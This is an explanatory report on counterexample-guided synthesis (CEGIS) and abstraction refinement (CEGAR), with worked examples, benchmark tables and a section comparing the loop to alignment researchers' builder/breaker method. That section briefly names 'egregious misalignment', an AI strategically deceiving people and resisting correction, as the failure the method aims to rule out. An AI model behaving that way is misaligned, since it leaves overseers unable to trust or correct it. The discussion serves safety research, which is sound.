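# Counterexample-guided synthesis and refinement, and what the loops guarantee without a formal specification

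## The problem that counterexample loops solve

Many problems in logic and computer science have the form "Is there a candidate *x* such that the property P(*x*, *y*) holds for every case *y*?" For example, writing a sorting program means finding one program (*x*) that puts every possible list (*y*) in order. In logical notation, this question is written ∃*x* ∀*y* P(*x*, *y*), where the symbols ∃ ("there exists") and ∀ ("for every") are called quantifiers.

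Counterexample-guided loops are a family of methods for answering such questions. One part proposes a candidate, another looks for a case that breaks it, and the next candidate must handle every case that broke an earlier one. The two best-known methods are counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), which searches for programs, and counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), which checks an existing system through a simplified model of it. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, work in a similar way on proposals written in ordinary prose.

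### Why two quantifiers are harder than one

Computers handle a single quantifier fairly well. A SAT solver is a program that either finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist, so it answers "there exists" questions directly. It also answers "for every" questions by searching for a case where the property fails. If there is none, the property always holds.

This no longer works when one quantifier is nested inside the other. The University of Washington's *Theory*, a lecture from a course on solvers, gives a small example. The task is to find one number *c* such that *c*·*x* = *x* + *x* for every integer *x*. If we give a solver the equation with both *c* and *x* as unknowns, it returns *c* = 0 and *x* = 0. This pair satisfies the equation, but we wanted one *c* that works for all *x*, and the solver only searched for some pair that works.

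Writing out every case in place of "for every *y*", as P(*x*, *y*₁) and P(*x*, *y*₂) and so on, makes the formula grow exponentially with the number of variables in *y*. Janota and Marques-Silva reject the method for this reason in *Abstraction-Based Algorithm for 2QBF*. *CEGIS and Synthesis*, a textbook chapter for the modelling tool Forge, gives the example of finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the points of a network with the lowest total weight. To state that a tree has the lowest weight, the formula must compare it with every other set of edges. A network of only five points has 25 possible edges (counting both directions and loops), and so 33,554,432 sets of edges.

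Trying candidates one at a time also takes too long. Bodik and Torlak (2012), in *Synthesizing Programs with Constraint Solvers*, estimate that there are about 10³⁰ possible programs for one list structure shared by several processes. At one second per check, the search would take longer than the age of the universe. A template that fixes most of the program and leaves a few blanks cuts the number to about 10⁹, but the search would still take 10 to 100 days.

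The problem is also difficult because even checking a candidate solution requires a search. Confirming that a given *x* works means ruling out every *y* that might break it, whereas a finished sudoku grid is quick to check even if the solution was hard to find. For formulas over true/false variables, the problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which is one level above NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

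### The loop in four steps

The loop avoids the nested question by alternating between two simpler ones.

1. Pick any *x*, and start with an empty store of cases.
2. Keep *x* fixed and look for a *y* that makes P(*x*, *y*) false. If there is none, stop: *x* is a solution.
3. Add that *y* to the store.
4. Look for an *x* that satisfies P with every stored *y*. If there is none, stop: the problem has no solution. Otherwise return to step 2 with the new *x*.

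Each step contains at most one quantifier. In step 2, *x* is already known, so the only question is whether a bad *y* exists. In step 4, the store is a finite list, so "for every stored *y*" can be written out as P(*x*, *y*₁) and … and P(*x*, *y*ₖ), leaving only "there exists an *x*". Steps 1 and 3 involve no search. If step 4 shows that no *x* works for the stored cases, then no *x* works for every *y*.

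Janota and Marques-Silva work through a small example. Every variable is 0 or 1, and the question is whether some choice of *x*₁ and *x*₂ makes "(*x*₁ or *y*₁) and (*x*₂ or *y*₂)" true for all four choices of *y*₁ and *y*₂. The first candidate sets both *x*'s to 0. It fails when *y*₁ = 1 and *y*₂ = 0, where the formula reduces to *x*₂ = 1. The next candidate, *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1, fails when *y*₁ = 0 and *y*₂ = 1, which adds the constraint *x*₁ = 1. The only remaining candidate sets both *x*'s to 1, and it works in all four cases. The loop needed two counterexamples to find it, but would have needed only one if the solver had returned *y*₁ = *y*₂ = 0 in the first round, so the number of rounds depends on which counterexamples the solver returns.

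The loop saves work because each stored counterexample eliminates both the candidate that produced it and every other candidate that would have failed on the same input, as Solar-Lezama explains in *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (2018). Bodik and Torlak report that the loop needed three rounds and about a minute for the shared list structure, which had 10⁹ candidates. Janota and Marques-Silva's prototype of the loop solved 1,305 of 1,602 test formulas, while the better of two established solvers solved 1,197. The Forge chapter compares the loop with a direct "for every" query to the solver Z3. For a program that clamps a number between a minimum and a maximum, the loop took about 0.3 seconds and the direct query hit the 60-second limit. Those timings come from a single run. On a harder task, counting the 1-bits in a number, both methods ran out of time.

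Counterexamples are not always this informative. Dutertre's *Solving Exists/Forall Problems With Yices* gives the example of finding an *x* that differs from *h*(*y*) for every *y*, where *h* is some function. Each counterexample *y* rules out exactly one candidate, the value *h*(*y*), so the loop goes back to trying candidates one by one.

CEGIS and CEGAR were developed for different tasks, but at this level of description they are hard to tell apart. Janota and Marques-Silva call the loop above CEGAR. They regard the stored cases as a simplified version of the full problem, and each new case makes the simplification more faithful. The University of Washington lecture describes the same alternation for programs and calls it CEGIS. *QBF Solving by Counterexample-guided Expansion* (2016) generalizes CEGIS to formulas with many alternating quantifiers and describes the result as similar to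 RAReQS, a solver from the CEGAR line of work. One difference that causes confusion is that when engineers use CEGAR to check a system, the *x* they search for is usually an error, and the good outcome is that none exists.

### The vocabulary, and what "correct" is relative to

The literature has several names for each part of the loop. The table lists the name this report uses for each part and illustrates it with the doubling problem, which is to find a *c* such that *c*·*x* = *x* + *x*.

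| Term | Meaning | In the doubling problem |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A precise statement of which behaviours count as correct, against which a machine can check a candidate | *c*·*x* = *x* + *x* for every integer *x* |
| Candidate space | All the candidates the loop may consider | The integers, as values of *c* |
| Proposer | The part that produces candidates (also synthesizer, learner or builder) | A solver that looks for a *c* that fits every stored *x* |
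| Checker | The part that looks for failures (also verifier, oracle, teacher or breaker) | A solver that looks for an *x* where the two sides differ |
| Counterexample | A specific case in which a candidate fails | *x* = 1, against the candidate *c* = 0 |
| Sound checker | A checker that never accepts a candidate that violates the specification | A checker that tries only *x* = 0 is not sound, since it accepts *c* = 7 |
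| Termination | The property that the loop is sure to end after finitely many rounds | If *c* must lie between 0 and 9, ten rounds are enough, because no failed value can return |

A sound checker accepts only correct programs, but it may also reject a correct program because it cannot find a proof. Solar-Lezama describes a standard method with this limitation. Bounded model checking has the opposite weakness. It examines a program's executions only up to a fixed length, so it can miss a failure that occurs later, and passing the check does not prove the program correct.

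Whether the loop terminates depends heavily on the candidate space. In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, Jha and Seshia (2015) note that termination is easy to guarantee when the space is finite, but not when it is infinite. Dutertre gives the example of asking whether some number is smaller than every number. No such number exists, but the basic loop runs forever without reaching that answer. It can always propose a number smaller than the finitely many counterexamples it has collected, and a still smaller number always refutes the proposal.

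A specification is easy to get wrong, even for a familiar task. Solar-Lezama's lecture presents several attempts to specify sorting. An early one accepts [5, 5, 5, 5, 5] as the sorted form of [3, 2, 4, 2, 1]. Requiring every element of the output to occur in the input still allows [3, 3, 3, 3, 3], and also requiring every element of the input to occur in the output still allows [1, 2, 3, 4, 4]. A sound checker would approve each of these outputs under the corresponding definition, because it checks only whether a program meets the specification, not whether the specification captures what the programmer wanted.

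### The same loop with a proposal in place of a program

A quantified formula can also be read as a game. *Solving QBF with Counterexample Guided Refinement* (Janota, Klieber and colleagues, 2012) describes a game in which an existential player chooses *x*, a universal player answers with *y*, and the existential player wins if these values make the formula true. A winning *x* is one to which the universal player has no winning reply.

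Alignment researchers play a looser version of this game. A builder proposes a way of training an AI system that should keep it from turning against its developers. A breaker responds with a plausible story in which the developers follow the proposal and the system is dangerous anyway. The builder then repairs or replaces the proposal. One person can play both parts. In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano (2021) describes alternating between thinking of a plausible algorithm and a plausible story about how it fails. He wants an algorithm for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in "egregious misalignment", meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* treats this post and the methodology section of *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which uses the names builder and breaker, as descriptions of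 the same basic research loop.

The comparison with formal methods comes from the comments under Christiano's post. A forum user, Nisan, said that Christiano's method resembled a general problem-solving method called red-penning. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that both were counterexample-guided techniques and described the loop, which never solves for two quantifiers at once. The reply appears under Shah's name in *All of Nisan's Comments + Replies*. Shah wrote the aim of Christiano's method in the same form, "exists alignment proposal: forall plausible worlds", where the property P is that the proposal is safe in each such world. He named CEGIS and CEGAR as examples of the same approach in programming languages.

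The translation mostly fits well. Proposals correspond to *x*, plausible worlds to *y*, and a researcher's collected failure stories to the store. Shah's short version leaves out the exit in step 4, where no candidate handles the stored cases, but Christiano's method has something similar. He counts it as a second kind of victory if the failure stories combine into an argument that no algorithm could work. Shah's formula also omits Christiano's condition that a proposal must be competitive. Without that condition, a proposal to build no AI at all would pass, because it is safe in every world.

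The larger problem is that P itself is imprecise. Christiano concedes that his problem statement is "incredibly imprecise". He has no exact account of what makes a story plausible, or of which assumptions about reality a proposal may rely on. So the range of *y* and the test for each *y* are both unsettled. When Shah summarized the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, it seemed to him that one very general worry, that developers cannot fully control the patterns of thought a system learns, would count against any proposal. A breaker who could always give that reply would never let the loop end. Christiano answered that a story has to include how something bad happens and remain believable as he fills in more detail, though he granted that this was not a fully precise method. Shah still suspected that Christiano was relying on something in his head to accept some stories and reject others,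 but did not know what it was.

A proposer in the formal setting is in a similar position. As Jha and Seshia define the problem, the proposer has no direct access to the specification and learns about it only through the checker's answers. But those answers are based on a formula written down before the first round, which anyone who doubts a verdict can read, whereas the breaker's answers are based only on the breaker's judgment. CEGIS and CEGAR can go from "the checker found no counterexample" to "the candidate is correct in every case" because P is explicit. How much of that step is lost if nobody has written P down?

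## Finding a program from its failures: CEGIS step by step

CEGIS is the clearest case of how the loop works with a written specification, which we need to understand before judging what it loses without one. The candidate is a program, the specification is usually a simpler, slower program that gives the right answers, and solvers both propose candidates and check them. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) introduced the algorithm. The name CEGIS came two years later, according to Solar-Lezama's lecture notes.

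### Programs with holes

Solar-Lezama and colleagues built the SKETCH system for programmers who know roughly how a piece of code should work but not all the details. The programmer writes a *sketch*, an ordinary program with holes, marked ??, in place of the difficult parts. The programmer also supplies a specification, typically a slow but obviously correct program for the same task. SKETCH must fill the holes so that both programs give the same output on every input.

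One of their examples finds the rightmost 0 in a binary number. For 10100111 the answer is 00001000, where the single 1 marks the position. A program can check the bits one at a time, but a faster trick uses the fact that adding 1 to a number turns the 1s at its right end into 0s and the 0 before them into a 1. A programmer who half remembers this can write `~(x + ??) & (x + ??)`, where `~` flips every bit and `&` keeps only the 1s that appear in both numbers. SKETCH fills the holes with 0 and 1. Solar-Lezama (2012) reports in *Program sketching* that this takes less than a second for 32-bit numbers. With a different specification, the same sketch also yields a formula for the rightmost 1.

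Every hole stands for a number, but the number can encode another kind of choice. In *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis*, Solar-Lezama gives the example of swapping two variables *x* and *y* without using a third. The programmer remembers that each of the three steps replaces either *x* or *y* with "*x* xor *y*" (the number with a 1 in each binary digit where *x* and *y* differ). A hole with the value 0 or 1 decides which variable each step replaces. The three holes give eight candidate programs, and SKETCH finds that replacing *y*, then *x*, then *y* works.

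The candidate space is therefore the set of all ways to fill the holes. To search it, SKETCH unrolls the loops and copies each function into the place that calls it, until the whole sketch is a fixed circuit of logical operations. The bits that fill the holes become extra inputs to this circuit. If *x* is the program's ordinary input and *c* is the list of bits in the holes, the problem is

∃*c* ∀*x* Spec(*x*) = Sketch(*x*, *c*).

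Here *c* is the candidate and *x* is the case that might break it.

### Two solvers in alternation

The 2006 algorithm answers this question with two SAT solvers:

1. Pick a random input and put it in the store.
2. Ask the first solver for a *c* that makes the sketch agree with the specification on every stored input. If there is none, stop: no way of filling the holes works.
3. Keep that *c* fixed and ask the second solver for an input on which the sketch and the specification disagree. If there is none, stop and return the completed program.
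4. Add the failing input to the store and return to step 2.

The proposer's task in step 2 is easier than it looks because each stored input is a known number, so the specification's output on it is also known. However complicated the specification is, the proposer's formula contains only constraints of the form "on this input, the holes must produce this output". Solar-Lezama and colleagues therefore advise programmers not to rewrite a specification just to make the solver faster. Known inputs also simplify the sketch's side of the equation, which keeps the formula for each new counterexample small. The checker's formula can't be simplified this way, because the checker has to compare the two programs on inputs that aren't fixed in advance.

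### A search through 64 programs

An example small enough to do by hand shows how counterexamples narrow the search. Suppose the sketch is "if *x* ≥ *t*, return *x*; otherwise return *k*", where *t* and *k* are holes. Each hole can be any integer from 0 to 7, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 candidates. The input *x* has the same range. The specification is that the output must equal max(*x*, 3).

We start with the candidate *t* = 0, *k* = 0, which returns every input unchanged. It is wrong on inputs 0, 1 and 2, where the output should be 3. Suppose the checker returns 0. To output 3 on input 0, a program has to take the "otherwise" branch, so *t* must be at least 1, and *k* must be 3. This one counterexample removes 57 candidates and leaves 7. The full run looks like this:

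| Candidate | Inputs where it fails | Counterexample | What the counterexample requires | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 0, *k* = 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 0 | *k* = 3 and *t* ≥ 1 | 7 |
| *t* = 1, *k* = 3 | 1, 2 | 2 | *t* ≥ 3 | 5 |
| *t* = 7, *k* = 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 4 | *t* ≤ 4 | 2 |

The remaining candidates are *t* = 3 and *t* = 4, both with *k* = 3. They differ only in which branch handles the input 3, and both branches return 3 for that input. Whichever candidate the proposer picks, the checker finds no failing input and the loop ends.

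Now suppose the checker is less helpful. Every counterexample it returns is genuine, but it tends to pick inputs that rule out little:

| Candidate | Inputs where it fails | Counterexample | What the counterexample requires | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 0, *k* = 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 0 | *k* = 3 and *t* ≥ 1 | 7 |
| *t* = 1, *k* = 3 | 1, 2 | 1 | *t* ≥ 2 | 6 |
| *t* = 2, *k* = 3 | 2 | 2 | *t* ≥ 3 | 5 |
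| *t* = 7, *k* = 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 6 | *t* ≤ 6 | 4 |
| *t* = 6, *k* = 3 | 4, 5 | 5 | *t* ≤ 5 | 3 |
| *t* = 5, *k* = 3 | 4 | 4 | *t* ≤ 4 | 2 |

This run ends with the same two programs but needs six counterexamples instead of three. The best possible checker would need only two. Returning 2 for the first candidate would force *k* = 3 and *t* ≥ 3, and returning 4 next would leave only those two programs. The proposer's choices also affect the number of rounds. The first run would have ended one round earlier if the proposer had tried *t* = 3 instead of *t* = 7.

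### What the first system solved

Solar-Lezama and colleagues tested SKETCH on small but intricate routines, mostly on a 1.3 GHz Pentium 3. The table shows some of the largest versions they solved. A sketch with n bits in its holes has 2^n candidates.

| Problem | Bits in the holes | Rounds | Proposer's time (seconds) | Checker's time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of a 32-bit number | 45 | 24 | 52 | 3 |
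| Karatsuba's fast multiplication, 12-bit numbers | 63 | 8 | 52 | 2 |
| Dividing one polynomial by another, 15-bit numbers | 90 | 4 | 1 | 98 |
| Counting the 1s in a 16-bit number | 173 | 21 | 1,017 | 2 |
| Logarithm of a 24-bit number | 429 | 52 | 1,007 | 3 |
| Reversing a 64-bit number | 522 | 59 | 91 | 8 |
| Error-detecting checksum with 8 lookup tables | 8,192 | 511 | 224 | 589 |
| One round of the AES cipher | 32,768 | 655 | 791 | 3,942 |

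AES is a standard encryption method that scrambles a block of data in 14 similar rounds and a final one. Fast implementations replace most of the computation in a round with lookups in precomputed tables. The sketch left the contents of four such tables open, a total of 1,024 entries of 32 bits each. Any single input uses only a few of the entries, so the loop needed hundreds of counterexamples and about 79 minutes to fill them all. The finished cipher ran within 10% of the speed of OpenSSL's hand-optimized version and more than 900 times as fast as the specification.

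The number of rounds tends to grow with the number of bits in the holes, not with the number of possible inputs. But the number of rounds doesn't predict running time well. Dividing polynomials took four rounds and a minute and a half, almost all of it checking, while reversing a 64-bit number took 59 rounds and about the same time.

Solar-Lezama later found, on a wider set of problems, that the number of rounds rose by about one for every fifteen doublings of the number of distinct programs in the candidate space, although the fit was loose (R² of 0.67). He counted distinct programs because many ways of filling the holes give the same program. In our small example, the 64 candidates compute only 50 different functions, and a counterexample that removes one copy of a function removes all of them. The assumption behind these results, which he calls the bounded observation hypothesis, is that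 for most sketches a small set of inputs covers all the special cases, and any candidate that handles those inputs is correct on the rest.

This hypothesis is about the sketches that programmers tend to write, and some sketches violate it. When Solar-Lezama asked for a lookup table that adds two 4-bit numbers, the loop needed as many rounds as there were inputs, because each input determined only one entry. Where the hypothesis holds, it gives the loop an advantage over general-purpose tools. On a parity problem that SKETCH solved in 257 seconds, one prize-winning solver for quantified formulas had no answer after 20 minutes and another ran out of memory.

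### How wide to make the candidate space

The candidate space can be too narrow to contain the answer. To sketch a routine that reverses a linked list, for example, the programmer has to list the values that each assignment may use. Solar-Lezama notes that many programmers might forget to include `null`, the value that marks the end of a list. The loop would then report, correctly, that no way of filling the holes works, and the programmer would have to find out why. Solar-Lezama adds that debugging a partial program can be harder than debugging a complete one.

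But a wide space takes longer to search. Solar-Lezama and colleagues measured this with a program that counts the 1s in a 16-bit number, where the efficient method repeatedly shifts the number and masks out some of its bits. With the shifts, the masks and the number of steps all left open, the loop took 31 rounds and 1,594 seconds. When they added the hint that the first shift is 1 and each later shift is a multiple of the one before, the loop still took 29 rounds but finished in 22 seconds, so almost all of the speedup came from faster rounds. A different hint, that the two masks in each step are equal, cut the rounds to 16, but the loop still took 178 seconds.

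Widening the grammar, the set of rules for which expressions a candidate may contain, can also add rounds. In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) tested five synthesis tools with different grammars on 180 problems that involve loop invariants. A loop invariant is a condition that stays true each time a program goes through a loop, and engineers use it to prove the program correct. On one problem, the tool they studied most closely failed when it could use only equalities, but succeeded in 19 rounds and 0.32 seconds when it could also use inequalities. Each richer grammar took at least as many rounds, up to 88 rounds and 68 seconds with arbitrary integer arithmetic. The tool found exactly the same invariant with arbitrary arithmetic as it had found in 57 rounds with a simpler grammar.

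Padhi and colleagues attribute the extra rounds to overfitting, which in machine learning means that a model fits its training examples but fails on new ones. A richer grammar contains more programs that fit the stored counterexamples by accident, and the checker has to eliminate them. Suppose we replace the two holes in the max(*x*, 3) example with a table of eight outputs, one for each input. There are now 8⁸ candidates, about 16.8 million, and each counterexample fixes just one entry. A proposer that fills the unknown entries with 0 will need all eight inputs as counterexamples. In their experiments, however, the evidence suggests that delays usually came from the larger search space rather than from overfitting. Among the cases where a richer grammar slowed the tool down, the number of rounds went up in 27% and stayed the same in 67%.

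A programmer who does not know how wide a grammar a problem needs can try several at once. For each tool, Padhi and colleagues ran one copy per grammar, up to the chosen level, and stopped at the first success. This reduced the number of failures for all five tools. Because this approach needs a processor for each copy, they also built a version that searches the grammars in a single process and never tries the same expression twice. This version was on average five times as fast as the winner of the invariant track at a 2018 synthesis competition.

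### Which counterexample to return, and what to put in the store first

In the max(*x*, 3) example, the most useful counterexamples were 2 and 4, on either side of the point where the correct output starts to change. Pu, Miranda and colleagues (2017) saw something similar on a larger scale in *Selecting Representative Examples for Program Synthesis*. Their task was to recover a drawing program from a 32 × 32 pixel image, so a counterexample was a pixel that the candidate colored wrongly. They compared three rules for choosing it: the wrong pixel nearest the top left, a random wrong pixel, or the first wrong pixel in an arbitrary fixed order. The top-left rule worked best. They attribute this to such pixels tending to lie on the edges of shapes, but they regard it as a lucky match between the rule and the task.

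No known rule for choosing counterexamples works best everywhere. One obvious rule is to return the smallest failing input, which is also easy to read. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) proves that this does not change which programs the loop can find, but leaves open whether it changes the number of rounds. In our example, the smallest counterexample is the best choice against *t* = 7 and the worst against the first candidate. So it makes sense to control the choice when the programmer knows where the difficult cases are, and otherwise to take whatever the solver finds.

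Another option is to fill the store with random inputs before the first round. The 2006 algorithm starts with one, and Jha and Seshia note that many later versions of CEGIS also sample correct examples at random. Random inputs take little work to add, because finding the right output only requires running the specification, and each one may save a round. But a random input may rule out nothing, as with the input 7 in our example, on which all 64 programs return 7. A counterexample always rules out at least the current candidate.

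Random inputs are also likely to miss rare failures. *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (Polgreen, Abboud and Kroening, 2020) used a neural network to propose candidates from examples built largely from random inputs. The network solved nearly twice as many problems when counterexamples from failed candidates were added. This supports using a few random inputs to start the loop, but not using them in place of the checker.

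### Near-identical counterexamples, and constants from a theory solver

Sometimes each counterexample is almost the same as the one before. *Counterexample Guided Inductive Synthesis Modulo Theories* (Abate, David and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a function that must be negative when *x* is below 334,455 and 0 otherwise. Suppose we know that the program has the form "if *x* < ?, return −1; otherwise return 0", so only the constant is missing. The proposer tries 0, and the checker returns the counterexample *x* = 0. The proposer then tries 1, and the checker returns *x* = 1. If this continues, the loop will go through 334,455 counterexamples before it reaches the right constant.

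The unhelpful checker in the max(*x*, 3) example behaves the same way on a much smaller scale. A checker that happened to return 334,454 would rule out every constant that is too small with one counterexample, but the basic algorithm doesn't require it to return that value. In some problems, no such counterexample exists. In Dutertre's example of finding an *x* that differs from every *h*(*y*), each counterexample can rule out at most one candidate.

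Abate and colleagues' solution, CEGIS(T), separates the shape of a program from its constants. The T stands for a theory, such as the arithmetic of whole numbers, and a theory solver is a program that reasons directly about statements in that theory. When a candidate fails, CEGIS(T) replaces its constants with unknowns and uses the theory solver to check whether any values for them would make the program correct on every input. If such values exist, the search ends; otherwise, the loop discards every program of that shape and continues.

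On the 334,455 problem, the first candidate might be "return 0". Replacing its constant with a variable gives "return *v*". The theory solver finds that *v* would have to be both negative and 0, so the loop never tries a program of this shape again. The next candidate might be "if *x* < 100, return −3; otherwise return 1". Its shape is right, but the constants 100 and 1 are wrong. The theory solver replaces all three constants with values that work (334,455, −1 and 0), and the loop finishes after two candidates.

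The theory solver's question again has the nested form "is there a *v* such that, for every *x*, …" that CEGIS was meant to avoid. It is more manageable here because the program's shape is fixed and only a few numbers are unknown. Abate and colleagues tried two methods. One was Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which algebraically removes variables from linear inequalities. The other was to pass the whole question to the solver Z3. They compared both with ordinary CEGIS and with CVC4, a solver with a built-in synthesizer, and allowed 10 minutes per problem.

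| Type of problem | Number of problems | Ordinary CEGIS | CEGIS(T), Fourier–Motzkin | CEGIS(T), Z3 | CVC4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariants | 48 | 16 | 16 | 33 | 6 |
| Bit manipulation and cipher circuits | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Long programs made of comparisons | 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Other | 19 | 14 | 12 | 16 | 11 |
| **All problems solved** | **80** | **35** | **33** | **56** | **30** |
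| Average time per solved problem (seconds) | | 22.4 | 51.8 | 34.1 | 1.3 |

Most of the gain came from the invariants, which often contain unusual constants. The choice of theory solver mattered a great deal, since the Fourier–Motzkin version solved slightly fewer problems than ordinary CEGIS. The comparison with CVC4 needs some caution because the researchers removed the templates that normally accompany many of these problems, as the templates already contained the constants. They acknowledge that CVC4's developers may not have fully tested it for such use. CVC4 was also much faster on the problems it solved, and did better on long comparison programs, such as finding the largest of ten numbers. CEGIS(T) tries short programs first, so it takes a long time to reach the right shape for a long program, and until then the theory solver can't help by filling in constants.

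A theory solver is therefore worth adding when the program depends on constants that the programmer cannot guess and the specification uses arithmetic that the solver can handle. It adds little if the difficulty lies in the program's structure.

### A solver that slows down as the store grows

The store grows with every failed candidate. As Solar-Lezama points out, the set of remaining candidates shrinks while the formula that describes it grows. In the AES experiment, the proposer averaged 1.2 seconds per round over the first 645 rounds and 3.4 seconds over the last ten. The checker slowed down even more, from 5 seconds to 50, although the researchers had switched it to a solver better at hard problems. The checker probably slowed down because late candidates are nearly correct, so few failing inputs are left to find.

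A larger store does not always make the search harder, though. Pu and colleagues compare the proposer's problem to a sudoku, where the first few numbers are easy to place because almost anything fits, the last few are easy because so little fits, and the ones in between are hard. Similarly, a medium-sized store can have enough constraints to make solutions rare but too few for the solver to rule out large parts of the space quickly.

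They found evidence of this when they asked for small automata, simple machines that accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s, to match 1,000 example strings. Ordinary CEGIS stored very few of the strings, yet it took by far the longest to solve the problem. A solver that received all 1,000 at once was much faster, but building such a large formula took time and memory. Pu and colleagues' method is a compromise. They train a neural network to predict the right output for each unused example from those already chosen, and repeatedly add the example whose correct output the network considers least likely. Once the network gives a high probability to the correct output of every remaining example, ordinary CEGIS takes over. For the drawings, this selected about 15% of the pixels in one example and gave the shortest average time. The method needs a list of examples with known answers, and a new network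 for each kind of problem.

When a proposer does not guarantee that a new candidate passes the stored tests, as when it changes a program at random, *Program Synthesis Explained* (2015) recommends running those tests before calling the slow checker, since most bad candidates fail them quickly. This saves no time when the proposer is a solver, because every candidate already passes the stored tests. A solver can instead keep what it has learned from one round to the next, since each new formula is the old one with a few constraints added. When Abate and colleagues tried this with ordinary CEGIS, individual rounds became faster, but the loop solved only one more problem (36 instead of 35), and the average time per solved problem rose from 22 to 42 seconds. They suspect that the solver was more likely to get stuck in an unpromising part of the search space because it started each round where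 it had left off, and they suggest running several copies in parallel.

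## Checking a system through a simplified model: CEGAR step by step

CEGIS searches for a new program, while CEGAR checks whether an existing system, such as a chip design or a device driver, can ever break its specification. The system is usually too large to check directly, so CEGAR checks a simplified model of it and improves the model whenever the model produces a false alarm.

### State explosion, and models that allow too much

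A state of a system is the values of all its variables at one moment. A model checker is a program that works out which states a system can reach and tests them against a specification. Each added bit of memory doubles the number of possible states, and engineers call this growth state explosion. A design with 500 latches (circuits that each hold one bit) has 2⁵⁰⁰ possible states, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰.

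Model checkers can handle more states if they describe sets of states with compact formulas instead of listing each state. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2003) reports that this raised the limit to more than 10²⁰ states and later to more than 10¹²⁰. But the savings vary unpredictably between designs, and large industrial designs were still too big to check.

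An abstraction is a simplified model that treats a group of states as one. It has a transition from group A to group B if some state in A can lead to some state in B. Every run of the real system therefore has a matching run in the model. If no run of the model reaches an error, no run of the system does either.

But the model also allows runs that the system does not have. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. We want to prove that it always returns to red. If we merge green and yellow into one group called "go", the model has a transition from "go" to itself, because green leads to yellow. The model can then stay in "go" forever. That run is a spurious counterexample, a failure that exists in the model but not in the system.

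Only some properties carry over from the model to the system. Clarke and colleagues prove that the step is valid for ACTL*, a logical language for statements about every run, such as "on every run, the light is eventually red". The step is not valid for "some run reaches state 5", since that run might exist only in the model. The states in each group must also agree on every basic fact used in the specification. If 4 and 5 shared a group, the model would not separate a harmless state from an error.

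### Build, check, replay, split

The method has four steps:

1. Group the system's states to build an abstraction.
2. Model-check the abstraction. If the property holds, stop: it also holds for the real system.
3. Otherwise, replay the abstract counterexample on the real system. If the system can follow it, stop and report the error.
4. If the system cannot follow it, split the group where the replay failed and return to step 2.

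In step 1, Clarke and colleagues collect the conditions that appear in the specification and in the program's branches, and group states that satisfy the same conditions. For example, suppose *x* and *y* range from 0 to 2, and the conditions are *x* = *y*, *x* < *y* and *y* = 2. The nine pairs of values then form five groups. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) are in the same group because *x* = *y* is true for both and the other two conditions are false for both.

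The replay in step 3 follows the abstract path one group at a time and tracks which real states the system could be in. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with an abstract counterexample that passes through four groups of three states, {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} and {10, 11, 12}. The real system can start in 1, 2 or 3 and move to 4, 5 or 6, but from there it can only reach 9 in the third group. State 9 has no transition to the fourth group, so the counterexample is spurious.

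State 7 caused the false alarm because it has a transition to the fourth group, but the system cannot reach it along this path. Step 4 must therefore put state 9 (the "dead-end" state) and state 7 (the "bad" state) in different groups. State 8 is "irrelevant" because the path neither reaches it nor continues from it, so it can go in either group.

The size of the new model depends on where the irrelevant states go. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the split with the fewest groups is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. They use a faster rule that puts the irrelevant states with the bad ones. This always removes the false alarm but may create more groups than necessary.

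Some counterexamples, like the traffic light that stays in "go", loop forever, but the replay can stop after a fixed number of rounds. If the smallest group in the loop contains *m* states, going around *m* + 1 times is enough, because by then the system must have visited some state in that group twice. A real run that returns to the same state can repeat forever.

On a finite system, the method always ends for properties whose counterexamples are paths or loops of this kind. Every refinement splits a group of states, so in the worst case the splitting continues until each group holds one state and the model is the same as the original system. On an infinite system, the splitting can continue forever, so the method may never end.

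### A counter that never reaches 5

Suppose a counter holds a number from 0 to 7, starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, so that 6 is followed by 0. We want to prove that it never reaches 5. The real run is 0, 2, 4, 6, 0 and so on, so it clearly never does, but the example shows how much the proof depends on how we split the states into groups.

We start with two groups, {5} and "others", which contains all the other states. The first abstract counterexample goes from "others" to 5, because 3 is in "others" and 3 + 2 = 5. When we replay it, the counter starts at 0 and moves to 2 instead of 5, so the counterexample is spurious. State 0 is the dead end and 3 is the bad state.

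Splitting the others by parity gives the groups {0, 2, 4, 6}, {1, 3, 7} and {5}. Adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, so the model never leaves the first group, and this one refinement is enough to prove the property.

Suppose instead that we only split off the state that caused each false alarm:

| Groups | Abstract counterexample | What the real counter does | State to split off |
|---|---|---|---|
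| {5}, {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7} | others → 5 | Goes from 0 to 2, not 5 | 3 |
| {5}, {3}, {0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 7} | others → 3 → 5 | Goes from 0 to 2, not 3 | 1 |
| {5}, {3}, {1}, {0, 2, 4, 6, 7} | others → 1 → 3 → 5 | Goes from 0 to 2, not 1 | 7 |
| {5}, {3}, {1}, {7}, {0, 2, 4, 6} | None | | |

This takes three refinements. Clarke and colleagues' rule takes four, because it separates the dead-end state from everything else and so splits off 0, 2, 4 and 6 in turn.

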